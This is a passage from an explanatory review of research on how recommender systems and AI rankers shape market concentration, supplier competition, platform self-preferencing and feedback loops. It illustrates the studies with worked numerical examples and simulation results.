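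The brands in each industry appeared at fairly similar rates. Gini averaged 0.30 across the five industries in both rounds. In February, HHI ranged from 0.113 for business software to 0.176 for e-commerce, where 0.10 is the lowest possible value for ten brands. But answers to the same question were repetitive. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers.

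Company size was more concentrated than recommendations in every industry. Among the software brands, the Gini coefficient was 0.81 for size, measured mostly by annual revenue, and 0.19 for recommendations. The systems named HubSpot most often, although its revenue is less than a tenth of Salesforce's. Part of the gap comes from how the study counts recommendations. An answer can name several brands, and the study counts each one once per answer, so even a giant company cannot appear in more than 100% of answers.

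These figures describe only the chosen brands, not whole industries. Żatuchin selected ten leading or regional companies per industry, with an emphasis on Nordic and Baltic challengers. Adding ten software brands that no system named would raise that industry's Gini from 0.19 to about 0.60. The 50-brand sample also left out brands that the systems did recommend, such as Doxy.me, which appeared in every answer about offering telehealth.

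The questions are also limited because Żatuchin's team wrote them and 55 of them named at least one brand in the sample. The results also depend on recognising names correctly. In the first version, the program counted the letters "EY" inside words such as "they" and "key" as mentions of the accounting firm, which gave it 2,912 mentions. The corrected count is 437. Two language models checked a sample of the new labels, but Żatuchin had not finished checking them by hand.

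Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which makes tools for tracking how AI systems present brands, and states that the company had no influence on the research. The study measured a form of exposure and did not observe buyers, so it gives no evidence about sales.

### Why concentration alone does not prove harm

Suppose some of the shop's lamps flicker, and a new ranker directs buyers to the best lamp that doesn't flicker. HHI rises, and customers are better off. A ranker that promoted a flickering lamp because it had sold well in its first week could raise HHI by the same amount.

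Fleder and Hosanagar simulated the effects of ordinary collaborative filtering. When it only made customers aware of products, the Gini coefficient rose slightly and customers found products closer to their tastes. When recommendations also strongly influenced their choices, the Gini rose further and customers ended up with products that suited them less. Even then, the extra concentration may have some value, since people may enjoy watching a film their friends have also seen.

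Lower concentration is not proof of benefit either. In the model with two products, sales are most equal when black stays ahead, but this is also when the largest share of customers buy something they would not have chosen for themselves. On Netflix, random recommendations would reduce HHI by 2.5% but make users 16% less likely to watch anything.

An evaluator can learn more by showing a random sample of users the items that lost exposure. If those users buy these items as often as the popular ones and return them no more often, the ranker has probably been showing good products too rarely. If hardly anyone wants them, the concentration probably reflects buyers' preferences. Neither result would show whether new sellers can still enter the market, whether prices will rise or whether producers still have a reason to make something different.

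## Measuring competition among producers and sellers

Market shares at a single moment don't show how well competition is working. Suppose two shops each sell four lamps, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, so both have an HHI of 0.30. In the first shop, the same four companies have made the lamps for ten years and have just raised their prices. In the second, two of the lamps came out this spring and prices are falling. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator also has to measure whether newcomers can enter the market, whether producers survive, what the ranker rewards producers for making and what buyers pay.

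### Four indicators

| Question | Indicator | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Can newcomers enter? | Time to first exposure | Days from the listing of a new item until the first user sees it |
| Do producers survive? | Exit rate | Share of producers active at the start of a year who offer nothing by the end of it |
| What does the ranker reward? | Exposure relative to merit | An item's share of exposure divided by its share of merit |
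| What do buyers pay? | Price change | Change in the total price of a fixed set of products |

The evaluator should also report the share of new items that users saw within, say, 30 days, so that the measure includes items nobody saw. Exit rates should be measured against a comparison group, because some producers leave under any ranker. The evaluator should also look at which producers leave, since buyers lose little when a maker of faulty lamps quits.

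Merit is the hardest of these to measure. Suppose the shop shows an old lamp and a new one to randomly chosen visitors, and 4% buy the old lamp while 6% buy the new one. If merit means the purchase rate, the lamps have merit shares of 40% and 60%. If the ranker then gives the old lamp 900 of every 1,000 exposures, the old lamp's share of exposure is 2.25 times its merit share (0.90/0.40) and the new lamp's is 0.17 times its merit share (0.10/0.60). The visitors have to be chosen at random because the ranker's ordinary records depend on which items it showed to which visitors.

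*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI systems, with either equal shares or shares in proportion to merit as the target. Neither target is obviously right, because shoppers who knew both lamps well might all choose the better one, which would make its fair share 100%.

Buyers can pay more on average without any seller raising a price. If a $20 lamp and a $30 lamp each make up half of sales, and the $30 lamp's share then rises to 70%, the average payment rises from $25 to $27. Comparing prices for a fixed set of products separates this shift from a real price increase. An ordinary A/B test would detect the shift but miss a real price increase if sellers charge both test groups the same prices.

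### How a well-meaning ranker can weaken competition

A platform doesn't have to favour anyone on purpose to distort competition. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, assume that the platform sincerely tries to show people what suits them best. But it has incomplete data about their tastes, so its ranker makes errors that systematically favour some suppliers:

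| Bias | How it arises | Likely effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | The ranker has the most data on best sellers | One or two products dominate each category |
| Incumbency | New products have no purchase history | Better newcomers struggle to reach buyers |
| Homogeneity | The ranker keeps offering what a user already chose | Unusual products lose sales and funding |
| Conformity | People with similar profiles see similar items | Suppliers to different social groups stop competing |
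| Sparse data | Extreme reactions produce more reviews and clicks | Suppliers compete to provoke a reaction |

The effect of popularity bias on prices depends on whether a rival can overtake the most popular supplier. That supplier can charge more, or spend less on quality, because the ranker will keep sending it buyers. If a rival could take the top position by cutting its price, it might charge less than it would under an unbiased ranker, though Fletcher and colleagues expect average prices to be higher even then. If no rival has a realistic chance of taking the top position, all suppliers may raise their prices.

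Homogeneity bias can instead lower prices, since sellers of near-identical lamps have little to compete on except price, but buyers would then have fewer kinds of lamp to choose from. Under conformity bias, two equally good lamps may hardly compete. If students see only one and pensioners only the other, neither maker has much reason to match the other's price.

The article makes these arguments from first principles, without its own model or data. It also gives reasons for caution. Popularity can help the best products reach the top, and physical shops with limited shelf space also favour popular products, so a biased ranker may still be better than the shops it replaces.

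Fletcher and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which customers of a video-on-demand service became much less sensitive to a video's price when the video appeared in a particularly prominent position. A seller who expects to hold such a position therefore has a reason to charge more.

### Better matches and higher prices

Economic models differ on how a ranker affects prices. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main approaches. If recommendations make it easier to inspect each product, people compare more products, so sellers have to compete harder. But if a ranker mainly decides which product each person sees first, people may find something suitable at once and stop looking, which can weaken competition.

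The review tested the second possibility in a simulation. Shoppers wanted one item from a range of substitutes, such as travel guides to California. Without recommendations, they inspected guides in random order and incurred a search cost for each. With recommendations, they first saw the guide that a collaborative filter predicted they would like best, and could buy it or keep searching.

Recommendations raised shoppers' expected utility by up to 6%, but they also made sales more concentrated and raised prices by up to 16%. Both figures are maximums and may come from different simulated markets. Training the filter on choices it had already influenced increased concentration further, but this effect was secondary. This is some evidence that feedback loops are not the main cause of concentration, at least in this model.

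More data helped shoppers at first because better matches outweighed higher prices, but past a certain amount of data, the price increases outweighed the better matches. In related work, the same team simulated a rule requiring the platform to recommend the same products to everyone. Prices fell, but matches worsened so much that shoppers were worse off overall, so an evaluator who reported only the price change would have wrongly recommended the rule.

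A platform can also influence prices directly. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) uses a model of Airbnb to estimate the effect of offering hosts a pricing algorithm that maximises the company's commission. Commission revenue rises by 37.73% on average, while social welfare falls by 5.08%. The estimate leaves out any benefits of pricing algorithms and covers only the short run. Some hosts become less profitable, and if they leave, the policy may eventually harm the platform too.

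### When today's best match drives a producer out

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models producers who leave if their audience falls below a minimum. In this model, a ranker that always gives each user the best available match can make users worse off in the long run.

Suppose four people use the news app, and each reads one producer a week. A city newspaper and a neighbourhood reporter each need at least two readers to keep publishing. The table shows how much each person would value reading each producer.

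| Reader | Newspaper | Reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 10 | 2 |
| Lena | 10 | 2 |
| Ana | 6 | 5 |
| Tom | 1 | 10 |

The best match in the first week sends Omar, Lena and Ana to the newspaper and Tom to the reporter, for a total value of 36. With only one reader, the reporter quits. From the second week on, Tom has to read the newspaper and the total is 27. If the app sends Ana to the reporter too, the total is 35 every week and both producers survive.

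| Policy | Week 1 | Each later week | Total over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match today | 36 | 27 | 279 |
| Ana reads the reporter | 35 | 35 | 350 |

A one-week test would favour the policy that drives the reporter out. Sending Lena to the reporter would also keep both producers, but the weekly total would be only 28, so it matters which reader the app moves.

Mladenov and colleagues find the best assignment by constrained matching. In a simplified form, let $n_q$ be the number of requests of type $q$, $r_{qc}$ the value of answering one with producer $c$, and $x_{qc}$ the share of those requests that go to $c$. The variable $y_c$ is 1 if the platform keeps the producer and 0 if it does not, and $\nu_c$ is the producer's minimum audience. The platform chooses $x$ and $y$ to solve

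$$\max \sum_q\sum_c n_q x_{qc} r_{qc} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c x_{qc}=1,\quad x_{qc}\le y_c,\quad \sum_q n_q x_{qc} \ge \nu_c y_c$$

The first constraint gives every request an answer. The second stops the platform from using a producer it has decided not to keep, and the third gives every producer it keeps a large enough audience. The method can still drop a producer. If each producer in the example needed three readers, four people could support only one. The app would keep the newspaper, because the total would be 27 with the newspaper alone and 19 with the reporter alone.

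Saving one producer can endanger another. In an example by Mladenov and colleagues with six users and three producers, moving a user to the third producer leaves the second short of its minimum, so the best solution also moves a user from the first to the second. Finding the best solution soon becomes impractical as the number of producers grows, but they prove that a fast method can find a solution within a constant factor of the best. If demand is the same in every period, repeating the best single-period assignment gives the highest long-run average welfare.

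Those results are theorems about the model. In simulations where users were concentrated around popular topics, an average of 42.0 producers survived with constrained matching and 34.4 with best-match ranking. When users were spread evenly across topics, the averages were 48.0 and 43.8. Users' average welfare was higher with constrained matching in both cases, though some of the best-served users were worse off, as Ana is here. The platform can add a penalty for the largest loss to any one user, but this somewhat reduces total welfare.

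The model assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and the minimum audience each producer needs. A real platform could estimate these minimums from the audiences producers had before they left, but some producers may have lost readers because they had already stopped trying. Producers who knew about the rule would also have a reason to exaggerate the audience they needed. No new producers arrive in the model, and existing ones never change what they make.

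### What producers choose to make

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, drop that last assumption. Each producer chooses an item's genre and quality, and the ranker shows each user the item with the highest predicted value for that user. Producers want as many users as possible, minus the cost of making the item. If $u$ describes the user's tastes and $p$ the item, then

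$$\text{value} = u \cdot p \qquad\qquad \text{cost} = \lVert p\rVert^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly costs rise with the size of $p$. Suppose one user cares only about cycling, another cares only about cooking, and size is measured by Euclidean length. An item with a strength of 1 in one subject costs 1, so two specialised items cost 2. A single item with a strength of 1 in both has a length of $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}$, which is 1.41 if $\beta$ is 1, 2 if $\beta$ is 2, and 4 if $\beta$ is 4. Serving both users with one item is cheaper than making two specialised items only when $\beta$ is below 2.

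In this case too, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which all producers make the same genre exists exactly when $\beta$ is at most 2, however many producers there are. They also prove that producers earn zero profit in any such equilibrium, while specialised producers can earn a positive profit because they face less competition within their genre. More variety can therefore come with weaker competition, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a rise in either variety or producers' profits as proof that the market has become more competitive. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether buyers would pay for those profits.

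A platform's estimates of people's tastes also influence what producers make. These estimates are noisy, so platforms usually smooth them by shrinking each one towards zero, most strongly where data are scarce. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, Wang, Xu and Li (2025) ask how much smoothing is best when creators adapt their content to the estimates.

One of their examples has nine trend items, one niche item and a user whose true tastes are 0.8 for trend content and 0.6 for niche content. Without noise, a smoothing strength of $\lambda$ multiplies the trend estimate by $9/(9+\lambda)$ and the niche estimate by $1/(1+\lambda)$. The last two columns below show what the user gets from the recommended item, first when the catalogue is fixed and then when creators make an item of fixed size to match the estimate.

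| $\lambda$ | Estimated tastes (trend, niche) | Value from a fixed catalogue | Value from adapted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.38, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With a fixed catalogue, smoothing does no harm here because the ranker correctly picks a trend item every time. When the estimates are noisy, smoothing can help by keeping an unlucky estimate from making this user look like a niche fan. But creators who adapt their content to the estimate will reproduce any error in it, so heavy smoothing leaves the user with too little of the niche element.

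Wang and colleagues prove that for one user who prefers trend content, with enough noise and enough creators, the best smoothing strength is lower when creators adapt. For a user who prefers niche content, light smoothing is best whether or not creators adapt. In simulations with ten creators and 400 users who preferred trend content, the best strength was also lower when creators adapted. When the system recommended one item at a time, it was between 0.1 and 1 with adapting creators and at least 10 with a fixed catalogue. In simulations built from MovieLens ratings and Amazon video reviews, lighter smoothing was also better when creators adapted. A company that tunes its ranker on last year's catalogue may therefore smooth too much, although none of these studies observed how real creators respond.

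### Testing for self-preferencing

Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products over those of other sellers. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from doing this in their rankings. To test for it, an evaluator has to decide where the platform's products would have ranked without favouritism.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, compare two tests of whether a platform favors its own products. The first checks whether the platform's products rank higher than others with the same visible features, such as price and star rating. This test can wrongly indicate bias if the platform's products are better in ways that the data don't show. The second compares the sales of products ranked in the same position. For example, if the platform's own lamp sells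 50 units in third place and rivals' lamps usually sell 100 there, the platform has probably ranked its lamp too high. This test doesn't require data on everything that makes a product attractive, but it requires sales data and assumes that a high position helps all products equally.

In simulations with a known amount of bias, the test based on features was right 78% of the time and the test based on sales up to 98%. When there was no bias, the features test was right only 13% of the time. By design, the platform's products had hidden differences in appeal, so the features test would do better where researchers can observe most of what buyers care about.

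Most outsiders can't get sales data, so Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, used the test based on features and looked for a change over time. Waldfogel searched for 100 common terms every week on 22 national Amazon sites and analysed more than 8 million listings from mid-2023 to March 2024. Amazon's own brands ranked 24 places higher on average than other products with similar prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, Prime eligibility and sponsorship.

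The size of the gap alone doesn't prove favouritism, but its change over time is stronger evidence. The European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper on September 6, 2023. About two months later, the gap abruptly fell from around 30 places to around 20, while other major brands' rankings did not change. Shoppers' opinion of Amazon's brands is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so Amazon probably changed how it ranked them.

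It is less clear that the European law caused the change. The gap shrank outside the EU too, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month as the designation, partly over its search rankings. In its compliance report, Amazon denies that its ranking models treat its own products differently.

Most of the change came from a shift in which Amazon products appeared in the results. For the same product and search term, the average ranking worsened by only about two places, so an audit that followed a fixed list of products would have missed most of the effect. Waldfogel found no detectable change in the prices of Amazon's brands relative to other brands.

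Even real favouritism doesn't necessarily harm shoppers. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, ran a field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers, who mostly chose similar products and did not search any harder. The researchers estimate that removing the brands would reduce consumer welfare by 5.5%, and that moving them down the results would not increase it, because some shoppers prefer them. An earlier version of the paper by Farronato and colleagues attributed about a tenth of a similar loss to other sellers raising their prices. These are short-run estimates, so they don't show whether favouritism discourages new sellers from entering. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.)

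### AI systems as sellers and buyers

AI systems also compete for users, and people can switch between them at any time. In April 2026, Kim and colleagues published a simulation of such a market. Ten simulated users asked competing language models factual questions. After each answer, the user became more or less likely to choose that model again, depending only on whether the answer was correct. Six models took part in the first 100 rounds, and a seventh joined for the next 100.

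The two versions of the experiment had different newcomers. Qwen3 had the highest score on a separate test of the same questions, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a middling score. A model's merit share is its score divided by the total for all seven models. The shares of questions cover the last 100 rounds.

| Measure | Qwen3 joins late | DeepSeek V3.2 joins late |
|---|---|---|
| HHI before entry | 0.19 | 0.32 |
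| HHI after entry | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Newcomer's share of questions | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Newcomer's merit share | 28.9% | 13.2% |
| Share relative to merit | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Leader's share minus its merit share | 7.1 points | 28.9 points |

Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of its merit share because newcomers struggle in a concentrated market. This explanation is open to doubt because DeepSeek V3.2 took part from the start in the other version and still received only 11.6% of the questions in the last 100 rounds. Timing made a much bigger difference to Qwen3, which received 57.8% when it took part from the start and 36.0% when it joined late. With only ten users, small differences could easily be due to chance.

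The framework also measures retention, the share of a user's next questions that go to a model after the user first tries it. If Ana tries a model and then sends it seven of her next ten questions, its retention for her is 0.7. A specialised model can have a small market share but high retention, which may be enough for it to survive.

AI systems can also be buyers in this framework. A model that writes answers can choose among search services that supply it with evidence, and switch if the results are poor. The framework allows buyers to weigh quality against cost and speed, but the experiment included neither prices nor AI buyers. It therefore can't show whether AI buyers would make sellers compete harder on price.

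Sellers can also let algorithms set their prices and advertising bids. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) predicts that this can lower prices when searching takes shoppers a lot of effort. The researchers looked for evidence in a year of Amazon search results for 2,382 keywords, but their comparison is correlational, so it can't establish that the algorithms caused any difference in prices.

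## Simulating effects that build up over time

Suppose four people shop on the same website. In January, each buys a different item. By December, all four split their purchases equally between the same two items.

| Measure | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Different items each person buys | 1 | 2 |
| Different items the group buys | 4 | 2 |
| HHI, the sum of squared market shares | 0.25 | 0.50 |
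| Overlap between any two people's purchases | 0% | 100% |

Individual diversity has doubled while collective diversity has halved. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Both changes can happen together because people can each explore more while all exploring the same things. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated customers showed the same pattern.

Measuring how such changes develop over years is harder. A recommender system learns from choices that its earlier recommendations influenced, which creates a feedback loop. An A/B test of one or two weeks is too short to show the loop's long-term effects, so researchers often simulate them.

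### When simulation is the right tool

Simulation is useful when an effect would take years to appear, or when a test would require changing the ranker for everyone. It also lets an evaluator change one factor and keep the rest fixed. According to *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021), comparisons between real services cannot isolate a factor because the services differ in too many respects.

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two very different uses of models. In the 1950s, US Army engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and calibrated it with measurements from the bay. It suggested that the dam would not improve the water supply and would cause serious ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation had almost no realistic detail, but it showed that one simple preference among residents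 was enough to produce segregation.

Most simulations of recommender systems are closer to Schelling's model. They can show that a mechanism is able to produce an effect, but forecasting the effect's size on a real service would need the kind of calibration the engineers did.

### The loop and its assumptions

The loop has four steps, and the modeller has to make assumptions at each one:

1. Users choose items. The modeller decides how often they follow recommendations, which other items they know about and what they like.
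2. The system logs the choices. The modeller decides what they mean. A user who didn't buy an item may dislike it or may never have seen it, a problem that De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call exposure bias.
3. The company retrains the ranker. The modeller decides how often this happens and how much old data the ranker uses.
4. The ranker produces new lists. The modeller decides how long they are, whether people favour the top positions, and whether producers add or change items.

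### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this loop with purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, the Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, so buying a second brand of coffee would count as a repeat purchase.

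The team used the first six months of real data to train and test eight rankers. ItemKNN recommends items that tend to be chosen by the same people as the items a user has already chosen. BPR and NeuMF learn numerical descriptions of users and items. NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL use the network connecting users and items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 add information such as a user's age or a product's category.

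The simulation then ran for 24 months, with retraining every month. Each simulated user chose as many items each day as the real person had chosen on that date. The adoption rate $\eta$ is the probability that a choice comes from the ranker's list of 20 items. The chance of choosing item $i$ is

$$P(i)=\eta\,\frac{R_i}{\sum_{j\in K}R_j}+(1-\eta)\,\frac{e^{V_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in C}e^{V_j/\tau}}$$

The first term applies to items on the recommended list $K$, where $R_i$ is the ranker's score. The second applies to the items $C$ that the user knows about independently, where $V_i$ is an item's appeal and a higher $\tau$ makes choices more random. The set $C$ is 40% popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% unfamiliar items.

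Barlacchi and colleagues tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each configuration five times. They calculated the Gini coefficient for each user's choices (individual) and for all users' choices together (collective). A higher value means the choices are spread less evenly. They also measured the overlap between users' histories and counted each item's purchases and distinct buyers. The table shows how the 24-month results changed as adoption rose from 0 to 1.

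| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini | Changed mildly, ending lower for many rankers | Fell sharply for every ranker |
| Collective Gini | Rose for most rankers, and from 0.71 to 0.95 for SpectralCF | Changed little overall |
| Overlap between users | More than doubled for SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | Rose by 15% at most |

With SpectralCF on Amazon, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86.4%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF brought the leading artists almost no new listeners. Its individual Gini was lower because people redistributed their attention among artists they already played, so the decrease does not show that they explored new ones.

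At any fixed adoption rate, however, the average individual Gini rose throughout the 24 months. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory, because the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

### What happens without the ranker

Individual Gini rose "for all adoption rates", and the rates tested included zero. At zero adoption nobody takes a recommendation, so the ranker has no influence. If individual Gini also rises there, the ranker cannot be the only cause.

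The ranker's effect is the difference between runs with and without it in the same month. On Last.fm, individual Gini was lower when adoption was higher, which clearly favours the ranker. This comparison isolates the ranker's effect, whereas a change over time combines it with everything else in the model. Barlacchi and colleagues nevertheless treat the comparison as misleading because it is static.

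Part of the rise may come from the way the study measures diversity. It calculates individual Gini over the items in a user's accumulated history and leaves out items the user has never chosen. Suppose every second purchase Ana makes is coffee, and every other purchase is something new:

| Purchases so far | Coffee | Other items, bought once each | Individual Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
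| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.41 |

Ana's habits haven't changed, and she has now tried 11 items instead of two, but by this measure her diversity seems to be falling. The measure would also miss the change among the four shoppers, because a person who buys one item and a person who divides purchases equally between two both have an individual Gini of zero. Counting the different items in each month's purchases would avoid both problems.

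The rule for independent choices may also narrow consumption. It gives each item the appeal

$$V_i=c+G\log(1+s_i)+\frac{\lambda}{1+s_i}+\text{noise}$$

Here $c$ is the user's average number of interactions, $G$ is the user's individual Gini, $s_i$ is the item's popularity and $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items. Because $c$ is the same for every item, it doesn't affect the choice. $G$ determines how strongly popularity attracts the user. If one item has 999 purchases and another has nine, with $\tau = 1$ and no bonus or noise, a user with a Gini of 0.2 is 2.5 times as likely to choose the popular item as the other one, and a user with a Gini of 0.5 is ten times as likely. Uneven consumption therefore makes a user more likely to choose popular items, even when nobody uses the ranker.

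The collective result on Amazon is better evidence against some rankers, because the 0.71 figure comes from the runs with zero adoption. It still doesn't show that the feedback loop caused the increase. In the test before the simulation, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 recommended 4.1% and BPR 7.5%, while each of the other five recommended at least 39%. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR later produced the sharpest increases in collective Gini. A ranker that shows everyone the same few items will concentrate purchases even if the company never retrains it. The study had no runs without retraining, which would have separated this tendency from the effect of the loop.

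### The earlier paper from the same project

Four months earlier, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the loop increases individual diversity. Individual Gini fell by 11% to 35% as adoption rose from 0 to 1. The paper has the same loop, the same rule for independent choices and nearly the same authors. It tests six rankers and a list of the most popular items, using only Amazon data, with 2,191 users and three runs per configuration.

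The 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier one, but it is best read as a later stage of the same work, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The conclusion about individual diversity reversed mainly because the team began to compare months as well as adoption rates, not because it learned something new about how people shop.

The earlier paper is still useful for checking results for individual rankers. In the 2025 paper, SpectralCF increased the overlap between users only moderately, and another network-based ranker, LightGCN, had the strongest effect. In the 2026 paper, SpectralCF was among the rankers with the strongest effects. Both papers used Amazon purchases, so the difference probably comes from the selection of users, the years covered or the tuning. The rise from 0.71 to 0.95 is therefore a result for one configuration of SpectralCF and can differ in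 others.

### T-RECS and the value of controls

T-RECS is an open-source program for building such simulations. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (*T-RECS*, 2021) used it to repeat a study by Chaney and colleagues of whether recommendations make people's behaviour more alike. They ran each ranker 400 times, both with a single round of training and with retraining at every step. Users' choices became much more alike with repeated training, which is good evidence that retraining can add to the effect of the initial ranker. The Amazon study did not include this comparison.

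In another simulation, creators made more of whatever users had recently chosen from them. The range of items each creator made narrowed over time under every ranker, including one that recommended items at random. It narrowed more when the ranker favoured popular items or items that a user's contacts had chosen. Without the random ranker, an evaluator might have attributed all the narrowing to personalisation.

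The repeat of Chaney and colleagues' study also showed that such results can depend on how users are paired. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the ranker considered most similar, then measured the overlap in their choices. By that measure, every ranker made users more alike than an ideal ranker that knew their true tastes did. When Winecoff and colleagues changed one line of code to pair users by their true tastes instead, two of the rankers made users *less* alike than the ideal one did.

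Differing definitions also help explain why studies of filter bubbles disagree. Some measure whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others whether different people's choices converge. Winecoff and colleagues point out that in a simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike.

### Whether corrections last

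*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, May 2026) used simulation to test whether attempts to reduce popularity bias keep working. It appeared in the workshop proceedings of UMAP, a conference on user modelling and personalisation. It covered eight personalised rankers, a popularity list and four datasets of films, music and product reviews. In each of about 50 steps, every simulated user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it, and the rankers were then retrained.

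Recommendations became more concentrated over time for almost every combination of ranker and dataset. The simulated users had no preference for popular items, so this concentration must have come from the rankers and the original data. In the dataset from Epinions, a product review site, the average popularity of recommended items grew much faster than the rate of about one rating per item per step that a random ranker would have produced.

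The team tested two corrections. xQuAD moves less popular items up the list, while Calibration matches the list's mix of popular and obscure items to the user's history. On the larger film dataset, both reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but only with a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Epinions, where the data are much sparser, the benefit was sometimes small.

The random choices also limit what the study can show. A simulated user accepts an obscure film as readily as a famous one, while a real user might ignore the obscure film or leave the service. Rising accuracy scores don't show that the rankers are getting better at predicting real users' tastes, because simulated choices add no information about those tastes. After 50 steps on Epinions, the data would contain about 424,000 simulated ratings and 300,000 real ones, so the rankers would increasingly be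 predicting choices made from their own earlier lists.

### When opinions can change

The simulations so far mostly follow what people consume. Opinion-dynamics models also let recommendations change what people think. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, give each user and creator a position between −1 and 1 on each topic. In a simplified form, a user's next opinion is

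$$x_{t+1}=\lambda x_0+(1-\lambda)\big[(1-b)\,n_t+b\,c_t\big]$$

where $x_0$ is the user's initial opinion, $n_t$ is the average opinion in the user's social network and $c_t$ is the opinion in the recommended content. The user's stubbornness is $\lambda$, and $b$ is the influence of recommendations relative to the network. Suppose Ana starts at 0.4, her network averages 0.2, the recommended creator is at 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If $b$ is 0.5, Ana moves to 0.52. If $b$ is 0.1, she moves to 0.30, in the opposite direction.

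In the full model, creators also move towards their audiences. A ranker that always chose the closest match produced distinct clusters of opinion among 600 simulated users. Schüepp and colleagues then matched content to the average opinion of everyone within a given number of steps in the user's network. Using three steps reduced clustering sharply and kept satisfaction fairly high, but satisfaction was much lower with six steps.

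This model defines satisfaction only as how close content is to the user's opinion, so recommending content further from that opinion lowers satisfaction by definition. The study also used a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but it generated their opinions artificially and gave connected people similar ones.

The most important unknown is $b$. The null result of Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment suggests that $b$ may be small over a few months. A simulation built on the assumption of strong influence will produce strong effects, so its results cannot be evidence that the influence exists.

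### Language models as users

Researchers can also ask a language model to play each user. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model profiles based on real Amazon customers' histories. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated customer chose one item from a list of five, and the ranker retrained. These are the results for 19,412 simulated toy buyers:

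| Ranker | Type | Exposure Gini, first cycle | Exposure Gini, last cycle | Overlap between users' lists, last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.598 | 0.907 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.569 | 0.760 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.903 | 0.916 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative rankers are generally less prone to narrowing. Their results support this more clearly for office products than for toys. For office products, the overlap between users' lists ended at 0.064 for OneRec and 0.223 for SASRec. For toys, the generative rankers' Gini coefficients rose less than the traditional rankers' did, but they started so high that they had little room to rise, and they still ended higher. An evaluator choosing a ranker for small toy makers would care about the final level as well as the change.

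Language models may not be accurate substitutes for customers, even when they generate plausible reasons for their choices. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), most studies that measured variation found less of it among simulated people than among real ones. If simulated shoppers are too similar, a simulation could overstate how much a ranker makes shoppers' choices more alike.

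The way a simulated person is described can also change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or defect, and described the same player in prose, in bullet points or in a table. Changing only the format shifted one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's by one point. Simulated shoppers may be less sensitive, but Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the shoppers against real behaviour.

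### Checking a simulation

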